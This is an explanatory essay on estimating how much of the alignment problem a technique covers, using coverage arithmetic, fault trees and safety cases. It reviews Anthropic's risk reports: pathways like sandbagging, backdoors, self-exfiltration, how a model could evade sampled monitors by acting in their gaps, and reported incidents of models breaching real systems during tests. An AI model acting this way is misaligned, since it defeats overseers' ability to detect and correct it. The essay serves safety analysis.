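# How to judge how much of the alignment problem a partial technique covers

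## What does it mean to solve part of the alignment problem?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work focuses mostly on behaviour. The alignment problem is that nobody yet knows how to align AI systems reliably, least of all systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

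Developers have many alignment techniques but do not claim that any of them is complete. One reason, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that they mostly train models on human approval, which is a poor stand-in for good behaviour because people make mistakes and reward flattery. Even with a perfect training signal, a model can behave well in training and badly in a situation it has never seen. Developers also need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so anyone who finds a new way to cause one can use it before the model is trained to resist it.

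Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, hold that every technique has failure modes, which are conditions under which it has a real chance of not working. For example, if a technique relies on people to judge a model's answers, one of its failure modes is a question whose answer people cannot check. Failure modes are the usual argument for defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without leading to harm.

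Five techniques give an idea of the range:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly.
- AI debate: two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, on the bet that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor labels the examples from which a stronger model learns, in the hope that the stronger model picks up the intention without the mistakes.
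- Interpretability: researchers examine the computations inside a model, to learn why it gave an output or to catch signs of deception.
- Input and output filters: separate programs screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and leave the model itself alone.

All of these do some good. How much of the problem does any one of them solve?

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the expected harm in a stated problem that a technique removes:

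coverage = (expected harm before − expected harm after) ÷ expected harm before

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the ways harm could occur. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once all protections are in place, and it is never zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, compares residual risk to the risk of a radiological spill at a nuclear plant, because regulators, users and developers have to decide how much of it they will tolerate.

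Adding up the ways harm could come about requires first writing them down in a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm and by what steps. Each specific route from the system's behaviour to serious harm is called a pathway.

Suppose a company sells access to an AI model and also uses the model in its own research. Its threat model has three pathways. Outsiders could use the model to break into computer systems (50 units of expected harm a year). The model could sabotage the company's safety research (30 units). Or the model could destroy something valuable by mistake while doing a task for a customer (20 units). The units might be millions of dollars, but only the proportions matter here.

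The company installs a filter that looks for hacking requests. Three facts about the filter decide what it is worth:

- Its scope, meaning which failures it addresses. It addresses the first pathway and does nothing about the other two.
- Its efficacy, meaning how often it works against those failures. It works 80% of the time.
- Its reach, meaning the share of real use on which it is running. It runs on 90% of uses, because some business customers still connect through an old interface that has no filter.

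So the filter removes 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36 units out of 100. Its coverage is 36%, and 64 units of risk remain, including 14 in the pathway the filter addresses. Coverage differs from both scope (the filter deals with one of the three problems) and efficacy (it works 80% of the time, which is the figure a laboratory test would produce).

Real results often measure efficacy against one kind of failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training the model to reason about written rules before it acts. That is a high efficacy, roughly 90% or more, but calculating coverage also requires knowing how much of the total expected harm comes from scheming.

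### Why the factors multiply

Public health researchers studied the same problem decades ago, with medicines and vaccines instead of filters. Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace the idea of effective coverage to a 1978 World Health Organization paper and to a Canadian team under Peter Tugwell that reinvented it in 1985. Tugwell's team listed five hurdles between a treatment and a healthier patient: the service has to reach the patient, the diagnosis has to be right, the clinician has to follow the guidelines, the patient has to take the treatment, and the treatment has to work. If 80% of the patients who reach each hurdle clear it, only 33% clear all five. Karim and de Savigny report that treatments with an efficacy above 80% typically achieve less than 20% effective coverage in the field.

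*Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, uses the same arithmetic. It calculates residual risk as the original risk multiplied by (1 − κ), where κ is the effectiveness of a control, and a weighted version adds this up over several risks. κ is 1 for perfect mitigation and between 0 and 1 for partial mitigation. The paper's simple estimator for κ is one minus the ratio of incidents after the control to incidents before it. If a filter reduces hacking incidents from 50 to 14, κ is 0.72, which equals the 0.8 × 0.9 in the example.

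This estimator is a sensible way to measure protection against frequent incidents, but it fails for the sabotage pathway. If the model has never sabotaged anything, there were no incidents before the control, and the estimator divides by zero. The harms that worry alignment researchers most are largely of this type. The estimator also weights every incident equally, which is fine when incidents are similar but badly wrong if one is a thousand times worse than the rest.

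Plain multiplication also assumes that the unfiltered 10% of uses are no more dangerous than the filtered 90%. Suppose hackers find the old interface, and half of the hacking harm comes to run through it. The filter now removes 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 units, so coverage drops to 20% even though the filter still runs on 90% of uses. Reach should therefore be measured as a share of the harm, for which the share of traffic is only a stand-in. Tugwell's team found a similar pattern in medicine in 2006 when they split results by income, with effectiveness falling much more in services for the poorest patients.

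Open-weight models are an extreme case because anyone can download and run them, and a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a downloaded copy. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

Efficacy is also hard to judge, because it is seldom one number. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker AI judges to decide whether a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct. The stronger model argued for its answer, either alone or with a critic who could challenge it. The critic made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate in three of five pairings of models. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings is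 a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation for this pattern a hypothesis.

Debate may even make some judges less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one experimental setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The drop might be due to chance (p = 0.068). Still, a figure for how well debate works means little unless the judge is specified.

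### Half of what?

Whether a technique "covers half the problem" depends on how we measure the problem's size. Suppose the company's three pathways differ in probability and severity. Serious hacking has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cause a loss of 500 units. Sabotage has a 1% chance and would cause a loss of 3,000, and a serious blunder has a 40% chance and would cause a loss of 50. Multiplying each probability by its loss gives the same 50, 30 and 20 units as before. We can then compare three techniques, each aimed at a single pathway and each with the filter's 80% efficacy and 90% reach.

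| Pathway addressed | Share of the list of problems | Share of expected incidents removed | Share of expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by outsiders | 1 of 3 | 14% | 36% |
| Sabotage of research | 1 of 3 | 1% | 22% |
| Blunders | 1 of 3 | 56% | 14% |

The third technique prevents more than half of all incidents but has the lowest coverage of the three. The sabotage technique looks worthless when judged by incidents prevented, but it removes more expected harm than the technique that stops most of the accidents. Counting problems does not distinguish the three techniques.

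Counting the failure modes a technique avoids requires no estimates, but it does not show how much of the alignment problem the technique solves, because some failure modes may account for much more of the expected harm than others. Dung and Mai, for example, check seven techniques against seven general failure modes. By their table, RLHF avoids two of the seven, and representation engineering, an interpretability method that finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, avoids five. One of the two it does not avoid is a strong early tendency to deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals in order to avoid correction. If most of the expected harm comes from that failure mode, avoiding five others could solve very little of the problem. The table therefore does not show that representation engineering solves more of the problem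 than RLHF, and Dung and Mai do not present it as a measure of coverage.

*Measuring universal health coverage based on an index of effective coverage*, a study of 204 countries and territories, weights each health service by how much it could improve health in that place and year, so diabetes care counts for more where diabetes is a heavier burden.

For AI, the hard part is estimating the weights. The company can test its filter, but the 30 units for sabotage are a guess about something that has never happened. If the true figure is 130, the total is 200 and the filter's coverage is 18%, half of what the company believed, even though it was right about the filter itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for expressing such guesses as numbers anyway, for example as expected annual damage in dollars, because later events can prove a number wrong much more easily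 than a word like "significantly". Few developers do this. Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

People also disagree about what the alignment problem is. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts it as solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get their main benefits, and have avoided a loss of control. Loss of control here means that AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominant. Carlsmith says people have "handled" the problem if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematics, and "avoided" it if nobody builds them.

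Other writers want more, such as safety at all scales (up to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build), permanent safety, or AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Carlsmith rejects these as the target, arguing that safe superintelligent AIs could work on whatever problems remain. So a technique that keeps the first superintelligent agents safe and fails on anything stronger could solve the whole problem by Carlsmith's standard, but only a small part of it if the goal is safety at all scales.

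The company's filter addresses hacking by outsiders, which is deliberate misuse by people. Carlsmith's problem leaves out such misuse, so the filter covers none of the loss-of-control problem.

### Today's systems and later ones

When people specify the denominator, they most often omit the system's capability. Suppose the company upgrades its model and gives it much more of the research. Sabotage could now do much more damage, so that pathway grows from 30 units to 330 while the others stay the same, and the total rises from 100 to 400. The filter still removes 36 units, but its coverage falls from 36% to 9%. Such an upgrade is plausible, since Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations.

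Something similar happens as countries grow richer. *Effective Coverage* (Ng, Fullman and colleagues, 2014) describes how the burden of illness shifts from infectious diseases to chronic ones. A vaccination programme can keep its efficacy and reach during this shift and still address a shrinking share of illness.

A technique can also get worse. If the new model is better at disguising harmful output and the filter's efficacy falls to 40%, the filter removes 18 of the 400 units, and coverage is 4.5%. This kind of decline is nearly inherent to RLHF, because human raters can reward true statements only while they can tell which statements are true. Dung and Mai conclude that the method fails for systems sufficiently far beyond human skill. RLHF could therefore cover much of the harm from a chatbot that writes letters but little of the harm from a system whose work no rater can follow.

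Weak-to-strong training partly overcomes that limit. According to the research that *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews, strong models can outperform their weak teachers, but they still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. The teachers' errors also harm performance far more when the new tasks differ from the familiar ones.

Some techniques may keep working as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues got their gains from debate on the most capable pairings of models. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested four oversight games and found that the overseer's success rate fell in all of them as the system under oversight grew stronger. The two results are consistent if success depends more on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system than on the capability of either. Overseers that improve as fast as the systems they watch might then stay effective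 for a long time. For weak-to-strong training, Dung and Mai see the danger in a sudden jump in capability that would leave the current generation of models too weak to supervise the next.

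## How can the problem be divided without leaving parts out?

Every coverage figure for the example company depends on its three pathways being the only ones. If the staff forgot a pathway, the total is too small and every technique looks better than it is. This mistake is hard to catch because checking the listed pathways doesn't reveal a missing one.

### From a list to an estimate

Threat-model decomposition means splitting a threat model into parts small enough to estimate. The company first lists pathways, then estimates the probability and harm of each. These steps produced the 50, 30 and 20 units.

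Next it breaks each pathway into events that all have to happen, and marks which technique acts on which event. Sabotage had a 1% chance of happening in a year. The staff might have reached that figure by assuming a 10% chance that the model tries, a 20% chance that code reviewers miss the attempt, and a 50% chance that nobody spots the corrupted results before the company relies on them (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01). Training against scheming acts on the first event, an automated monitor on the second, and repeating the experiments on the third. A monitor that catches half of what the reviewers miss cuts the 20% to 10%, which removes 15 of the pathway's 30 units. The breakdown also shows side effects. If training makes the model attempt sabotage less often but also teaches it to hide its attempts, the 10% falls but the 20% rises.

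Finally, the company adds a line for pathways that nobody has thought of. The size of this line is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that these pathways add nothing to the problem. If the company puts 25 units there, the total becomes 125, and the filter, which still removes 36 units, covers 29% of the problem instead of 36%. With 100 units on that line, the filter covers 18%.

Engineers draw these breakdowns as fault trees, a method that Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The unwanted event is at the top, with its possible causes branching out below. At an "AND" gate, all the events below must happen to cause the one above, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an "OR" gate, any one is enough, and the probabilities of rare events roughly add. The company's tree would have an OR gate joining its pathways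 and an AND gate under sabotage. An event that appears under several branches can cause a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several protections together. A fault tree does not reveal causes that were left out of it.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the developer of the Claude models published in August, divides up the risk from real systems in this way. Its section on misalignment deals with Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The worry is that a model with broad access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

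1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research: the model holds back effort across many tasks.
2. Targeted undermining of safety research: the model sabotages particular projects.
3. Code backdoors: the model hides weaknesses in software that later misaligned models could exploit.
4. Data poisoning: the model corrupts the data from which later models will learn.
5. Self-exfiltration: the model copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own.
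6. Persistent rogue internal deployment: the model keeps running on the developer's own computers without permission.
7. Undermining research and development at other AI developers with large resources.
8. Undermining decisions within major governments.

Several of these do little damage by themselves. Spoiled safety research, for instance, mostly matters if a later system turns out to be dangerous. A footnote in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the previous February suggests a way to estimate this kind of harm. If sabotage by AI raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, say from 2% to 3%, the sabotage's expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. The company still needs a figure for the catastrophe's expected harm, but it can then compare sabotage with the other dangers on its list.

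### Nine factors

Anthropic defines total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its protections fail to stop. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. In words, the formula is:

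total risk = risk through the eight covered pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Misalignment is deliberately engineered if a person or an AI put it there on purpose, for example by poisoning training data. The other two terms are for misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic then splits the covered risk again:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

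Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Each of these terms is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that protections fail to stop

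So there are nine factors. Anthropic argues for most of them in numbered claims, which give ratings in words and not numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | See probability | Low (Claim 5) |

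In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the document, the blogger thezvi calls these splits accounting identities, true by definition but not obviously useful. They guarantee that every misaligned computation falls under exactly one term, but not that anyone can estimate the terms. The example company's blunders, worth 20 units, would not appear in the formula because Anthropic does not count an honest mistake as misalignment.

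### What the ratings rest on

The rating with the most direct evidence is the high one. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so it knows that some misalignment exists.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It found no such misalignment in earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. The training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably did not cause it. An alignment assessment of the two models found no sign of it. Anthropic rates the conclusion of each argument "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines the four to reach "very unlikely". This is sound if the arguments would fail for different reasons. However, the arguments from earlier models and from the assessment both depend on researchers being able to notice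 severe misalignment, so a model that was good at hiding it would weaken both.

The argument for Claim 5 is closer to a calculation. A misaligned model would probably need many attempts to do serious harm inside Anthropic. Monitors would cover some of those attempts and flag at least one, and staff would step in. According to thezvi, one monitor reads a 25% sample of the potentially consequential actions taken through the most common coding tools. Suppose it recognises half of the attempts it reads (an invented figure). It would then have a 12.5% chance of catching any single attempt, a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.875¹⁰), and a 93% chance of catching at least one of twenty.

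These odds hold only if the model can't tell which actions the monitor doesn't read. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A model that acted only in those gaps could make a thousand attempts without this monitor catching any.

Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, is weaker. thezvi finds little evidence for it beyond Anthropic's past experience, and doubts that pervasive and context-dependent misalignment really differ in how dangerous they are. The "context" could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave throughout deployment, and its misalignment would still count as context-dependent.

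### The claim under the other claims

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and picking the right moments to misbehave.

Claim 1 is not one of the nine factors, but Claims 2 to 6, which supply seven of them, all depend on it to some extent. The other two factors are the probability of known misalignment, which Anthropic has observed, and the harm from pervasive misalignment, which has no corresponding claim. Anthropic says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

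Suppose, to use invented numbers, that if Claim 1 is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and protections would fail to stop half of the harm. The risk is then 0.5% of the possible harm. If Claim 1 is false, the clean test results are much weaker evidence, so the chance might be 10%, and the protections might fail to stop 90% of the harm. The risk is then 9%, 18 times as much. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%, and two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Further evidence about the individual factors would barely change that part if it was gathered on the assumption that models can't hide things.

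More testing of Claim 1 would help, but only up to a point, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the chance that capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

### "We could think of no others"

The remaining two terms get much less attention. Claims 1 and 3 fill about twenty pages of the August report, while Claims 7 and 8 fill about two.

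Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which allows Anthropic to treat the risk through other pathways as low. The argument is roughly that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, came up with these eight pathways, and have an answer for each. This is some evidence, since competent people who search hard usually find the obvious dangers, but it is a different kind of evidence from a test result. None of the four limitations that Anthropic lists for this part of its report is about a missing pathway.

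thezvi rejects Claim 7 and compares the eight pathways to test data in machine learning. Developers judge a model on examples that they kept out of its training, because a good score on the training examples might not carry over to anything else. Anthropic built its protections with these eight pathways in mind. Success against them therefore says little about how the same protections would do against a ninth.

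Anthropic's earlier list was slightly different. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The pilot report identified nine "representative" pathways, a word that suggests a sample of the dangers rather than a full list. The February 2026 report named eight and added a short section headed "Other pathways".

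Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that planting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motive is open to thezvi's objection that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get a far worse result than they intended. For example, a disgruntled engineer who only wants a model to favour one company's products could help cause a disaster.

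### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk in this category as "very low but not negligible". In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

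Several such incidents had just become public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30 the company reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests because someone had misconfigured the test environment. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

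None of the eight pathways describes a break-in at an outside company during a test. Anthropic also didn't raise the rating by increasing one of the nine factors. It held that its claims still supported a very low covered risk, but moved the rating to "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. That was sensible, but the change came from a general allowance for surprise, which the formula doesn't include. The arithmetic is also a little odd. As thezvi points out, the total can't be "very low" if engineered misalignment is "low", as it is in Claim 8, because a sum is at least as large as its largest part.

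The February and August ratings also measure different things. The February threat model included research results that a model spoils "inadvertently" and innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April update and the August report both left out "honest mistakes". The featured model also changed, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and Model 2. The rating rose even though it covered a narrower problem, so a reader who compares only the two labels will probably underestimate the increase.

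thezvi considers the narrower definition a mistake. In an incident at OpenAI that summer, which ended with a model hacking the AI company Hugging Face, much of the harm was incidental, including damage to the process that trains new models. Spoiled training can ruin safety research whether or not a model meant to spoil it. There is a case for Anthropic's choice, since sloppy code and scheming call for different remedies and it helps to study them separately. The mistakes still need a line somewhere in the total.

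### Dividing up the research instead

Alignment researchers have also divided the problem by what a solution needs, or by which open questions people are working on. In *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria. Outer alignment means that a model which perfectly pursued the goal rewarded in training would do what people want. Inner alignment means that training would produce a model with that goal, rather than one that only behaves well during training. Training competitiveness means that developers could afford to build the system when rivals are taking cheaper routes, and performance competitiveness means that the finished system would be useful enough for people to choose it.

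Hubinger's four criteria work like the events under an AND gate, because a proposal has to meet all of them. One that meets only three may deliver very little, so it can't be counted as covering 75% of the problem. In 2020, the division suited its purpose of comparing complete plans for advanced AI that did not yet exist. It was not designed to measure how much harm comes from failing each criterion.

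The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) sorts the field's current research agendas by the "orthodox" alignment problems they address, meaning the difficulties that alignment theorists have long treated as central. It matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only 6 to corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

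Having four times as many agendas does not necessarily mean that value specification is four times better covered, because coverage also depends on how much harm each agenda removes and how much the agendas overlap. Suppose each of the 24 agendas would remove 5% of the harm from badly specified values. Together they would remove 71% of it (1 − 0.95²⁴) if they work independently, but only 5% if they all address the same cases. Six independent agendas that each removed 20% of the harm from failures of corrigibility would remove 74% of that harm.

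Agendas also differ in size, from one person's side project to a large team at a leading developer, and many have not produced a working technique. A problem may attract many agendas because it is easy to publish on, or because nobody has solved it. The problems also overlap. An AI may resist correction because its developers specified its values badly, and adding up the harm problem by problem would count that case twice. The review is most useful for spotting neglected problems, because current research does not cover a problem that has no agendas.

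### Finding the missing pathways

Some methods make it less likely that a list of the problem's parts will leave any out, and one gives a rough estimate of how many are missing, but none can prove that the list is complete.

Two teams can separately list the pathways to harm, then use the overlap to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one team lists 8 pathways, the other lists 6, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The teams have found 10 between them, so about 2 are missing. If both teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method also counts every pathway equally, even though one of the missing two could cause most of the harm.

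The lists have to be independent, which is rare. Anthropic (2025) showed its pilot report, including the redacted passages, to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 METR staff also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, working from the report alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers like these can find faults in an argument, but they have read the developer's list before making their own. Asking them for a list before they read the report would take very little effort.

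Structured hazard analysis replaces the open question "what could go wrong?" with a set of narrower ones. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts list every action that keeps a system under control. For each, they ask what would happen if it were not taken; if it were taken when it shouldn't be; if it came too early, too late or in the wrong order; or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. In a security test, one such action is cutting the model off from the internet. Asking what would happen if nobody did this leads to the possibility that the model attacks real computers while believing they are simulated, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July. That connection is easy to make in hindsight, however, and the method covers only the controls that somebody has put on the diagram of the system.

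Past incidents are the best check for parts of the problem that people failed to imagine, but people have to find those incidents first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a difficult search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins. That scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

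The fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the February report focused on. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident when the company rated the risk "very low" in February.

A developer with good incident records can use them to estimate how large the line for unknown pathways should be. For each incident, the developer checks whether the list, as it stood beforehand, included the pathway that led to it. If a fifth of the harm came through pathways that weren't listed, the example company's 25 units out of 125 would be about right. Small incidents are an imperfect guide to catastrophes, which may need a longer chain of events or a more capable model, but the estimate would at least be based on what the company's own list had missed.

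## What does a safety case show about the remaining risk?

Anthropic had to persuade its readers that "very low" and later "low" were the right ratings. Engineers have an established format for such arguments, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

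Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine the dangers of their own systems. A company could follow every rule about pipes and valves without considering what would happen if two of them failed at once. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and since 1992 British regulations have required safety cases for offshore installations. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft also had a safety case written in a standard notation.

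The developer starts by setting an objective. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer also states the conditions of use under which the argument holds, breaks the objective into smaller claims, and gives evidence for the most specific ones. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

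### What a monitor has to get right

The example company has an automated monitor that catches half of the sabotage that code reviewers miss, which cuts the sabotage pathway from 30 units to 15. A safety case for that figure would need at least five claims:

1. The monitor reads every change that the model makes to the code.
2. In tests, the monitor catches at least half of the sabotage that reviewers miss.
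3. Real sabotage would resemble the sabotage in the tests.
4. The model can't work out what the monitor overlooks and take advantage of it.
5. Staff act on the monitor's alerts before the company relies on the results.

The company's test supports only the claim about tests. The other four claims are assumptions the company was already making, probably without noticing. It also has to check those before it can credit the monitor with 15 units.

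### Five claims at 95%

Suppose the company is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, so learning whether one is true wouldn't change its confidence in the others. The argument needs all five to be true, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the company would have to be 99% sure of each claim.

The missing 23% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of sabotage, which the model might never attempt. If the monitor provides no benefit whenever a claim is false, its expected benefit is 77% of 15 units, or about 11.6, and 18.4 units remain in the pathway instead of 15. The true figure could be higher, because a model with information about what the monitor misses may also be more likely to attempt sabotage.

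Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a small part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to shut the system down. The claim depends on seven components, including supporting assumptions such as that the evidence is trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues assigned each component an invented confidence level between 60% and 90%, which gave about 17% confidence in the claim as a whole. Reaching 95% would take 99.3% confidence in every component, which they think would be extremely hard. A complete safety case has many more components.

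This arithmetic also penalises a company for being honest about its assumptions. If the company notices a sixth assumption and is 95% sure of it, its confidence falls from 77% to 74%, even though the argument always depended on that assumption. A safety case may therefore score high just because its writers stopped looking for assumptions early.

### Claims that fail together

The claims in a real safety case are rarely independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that in the cyberattack example, the same budget, staff and research might support detection, updating and shutdown.

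Being 95% sure of each of the company's five claims is compatible with anything from 75% to 95% confidence in the whole argument, depending on how often the claims are false together. The 77% figure, which assumes the claims are independent, is near the bottom of that range. Among 100 equally likely ways the world could be, each claim is false in five. If all the claims are false in the same five worlds, the argument holds in the other 95. If no two claims are ever false in the same world, one claim is false in each of 25 worlds, and the argument holds in the other 75.

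Doubts overlap when one cause, such as a model that is much more cunning than its test results suggest, could undermine several claims. They overlap less when claims compete for a resource such as staff time, because staff who spend more time improving the monitor have less time to answer its alerts.

Overlap between arguments weakens a safety case that needs only one of them to be sound. If two arguments are independent and each is 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. If both depend on the same test, that chance may be no better than 80%. A developer therefore can't tell whether overlap helps until it knows which claims are alternatives and which are all necessary.

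Barrett and colleagues discuss several ways to handle dependence between claims. The most cautious is to add up the doubts about each claim. Five doubts of 5% make 25%, so confidence is at least 75% however the claims are related. This works well for strong arguments but badly for weak ones. In the cyberattack example, the doubts add up to 150%, so the lower bound on confidence is zero. A second option is a Bayesian network, in which analysts estimate how likely each claim is given the truth or falsity of others. This is more realistic but requires many more estimates, and a developer that can barely justify one number per claim will struggle to justify several. A third option is to give extra credit for a second piece of evidence if the developer can argue that it relies on a different mechanism from the first.

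Barrett and colleagues propose producing the estimates with a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to pool expert judgement, using language models in place of human experts. Other people can repeat the exercise, which is an advantage over a private hunch. However, the models may share blind spots, so agreement among their estimates would not show that the estimates were right.

Engineers can also keep track of doubts without turning them into probabilities. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, recommends recording every "defeater", a reason part of the argument might be wrong, and how the developer dealt with it. Under this approach, if nobody has investigated a defeater, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score based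 on the same idea, such as 7 doubts resolved out of 8, but this score has the same weakness as counting failure modes.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind about real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

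Anthropic made four general claims in addition to its answers for each of the eight pathways. Three of the claims concern "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses each claim, based on the version METR received on 11 February.

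| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
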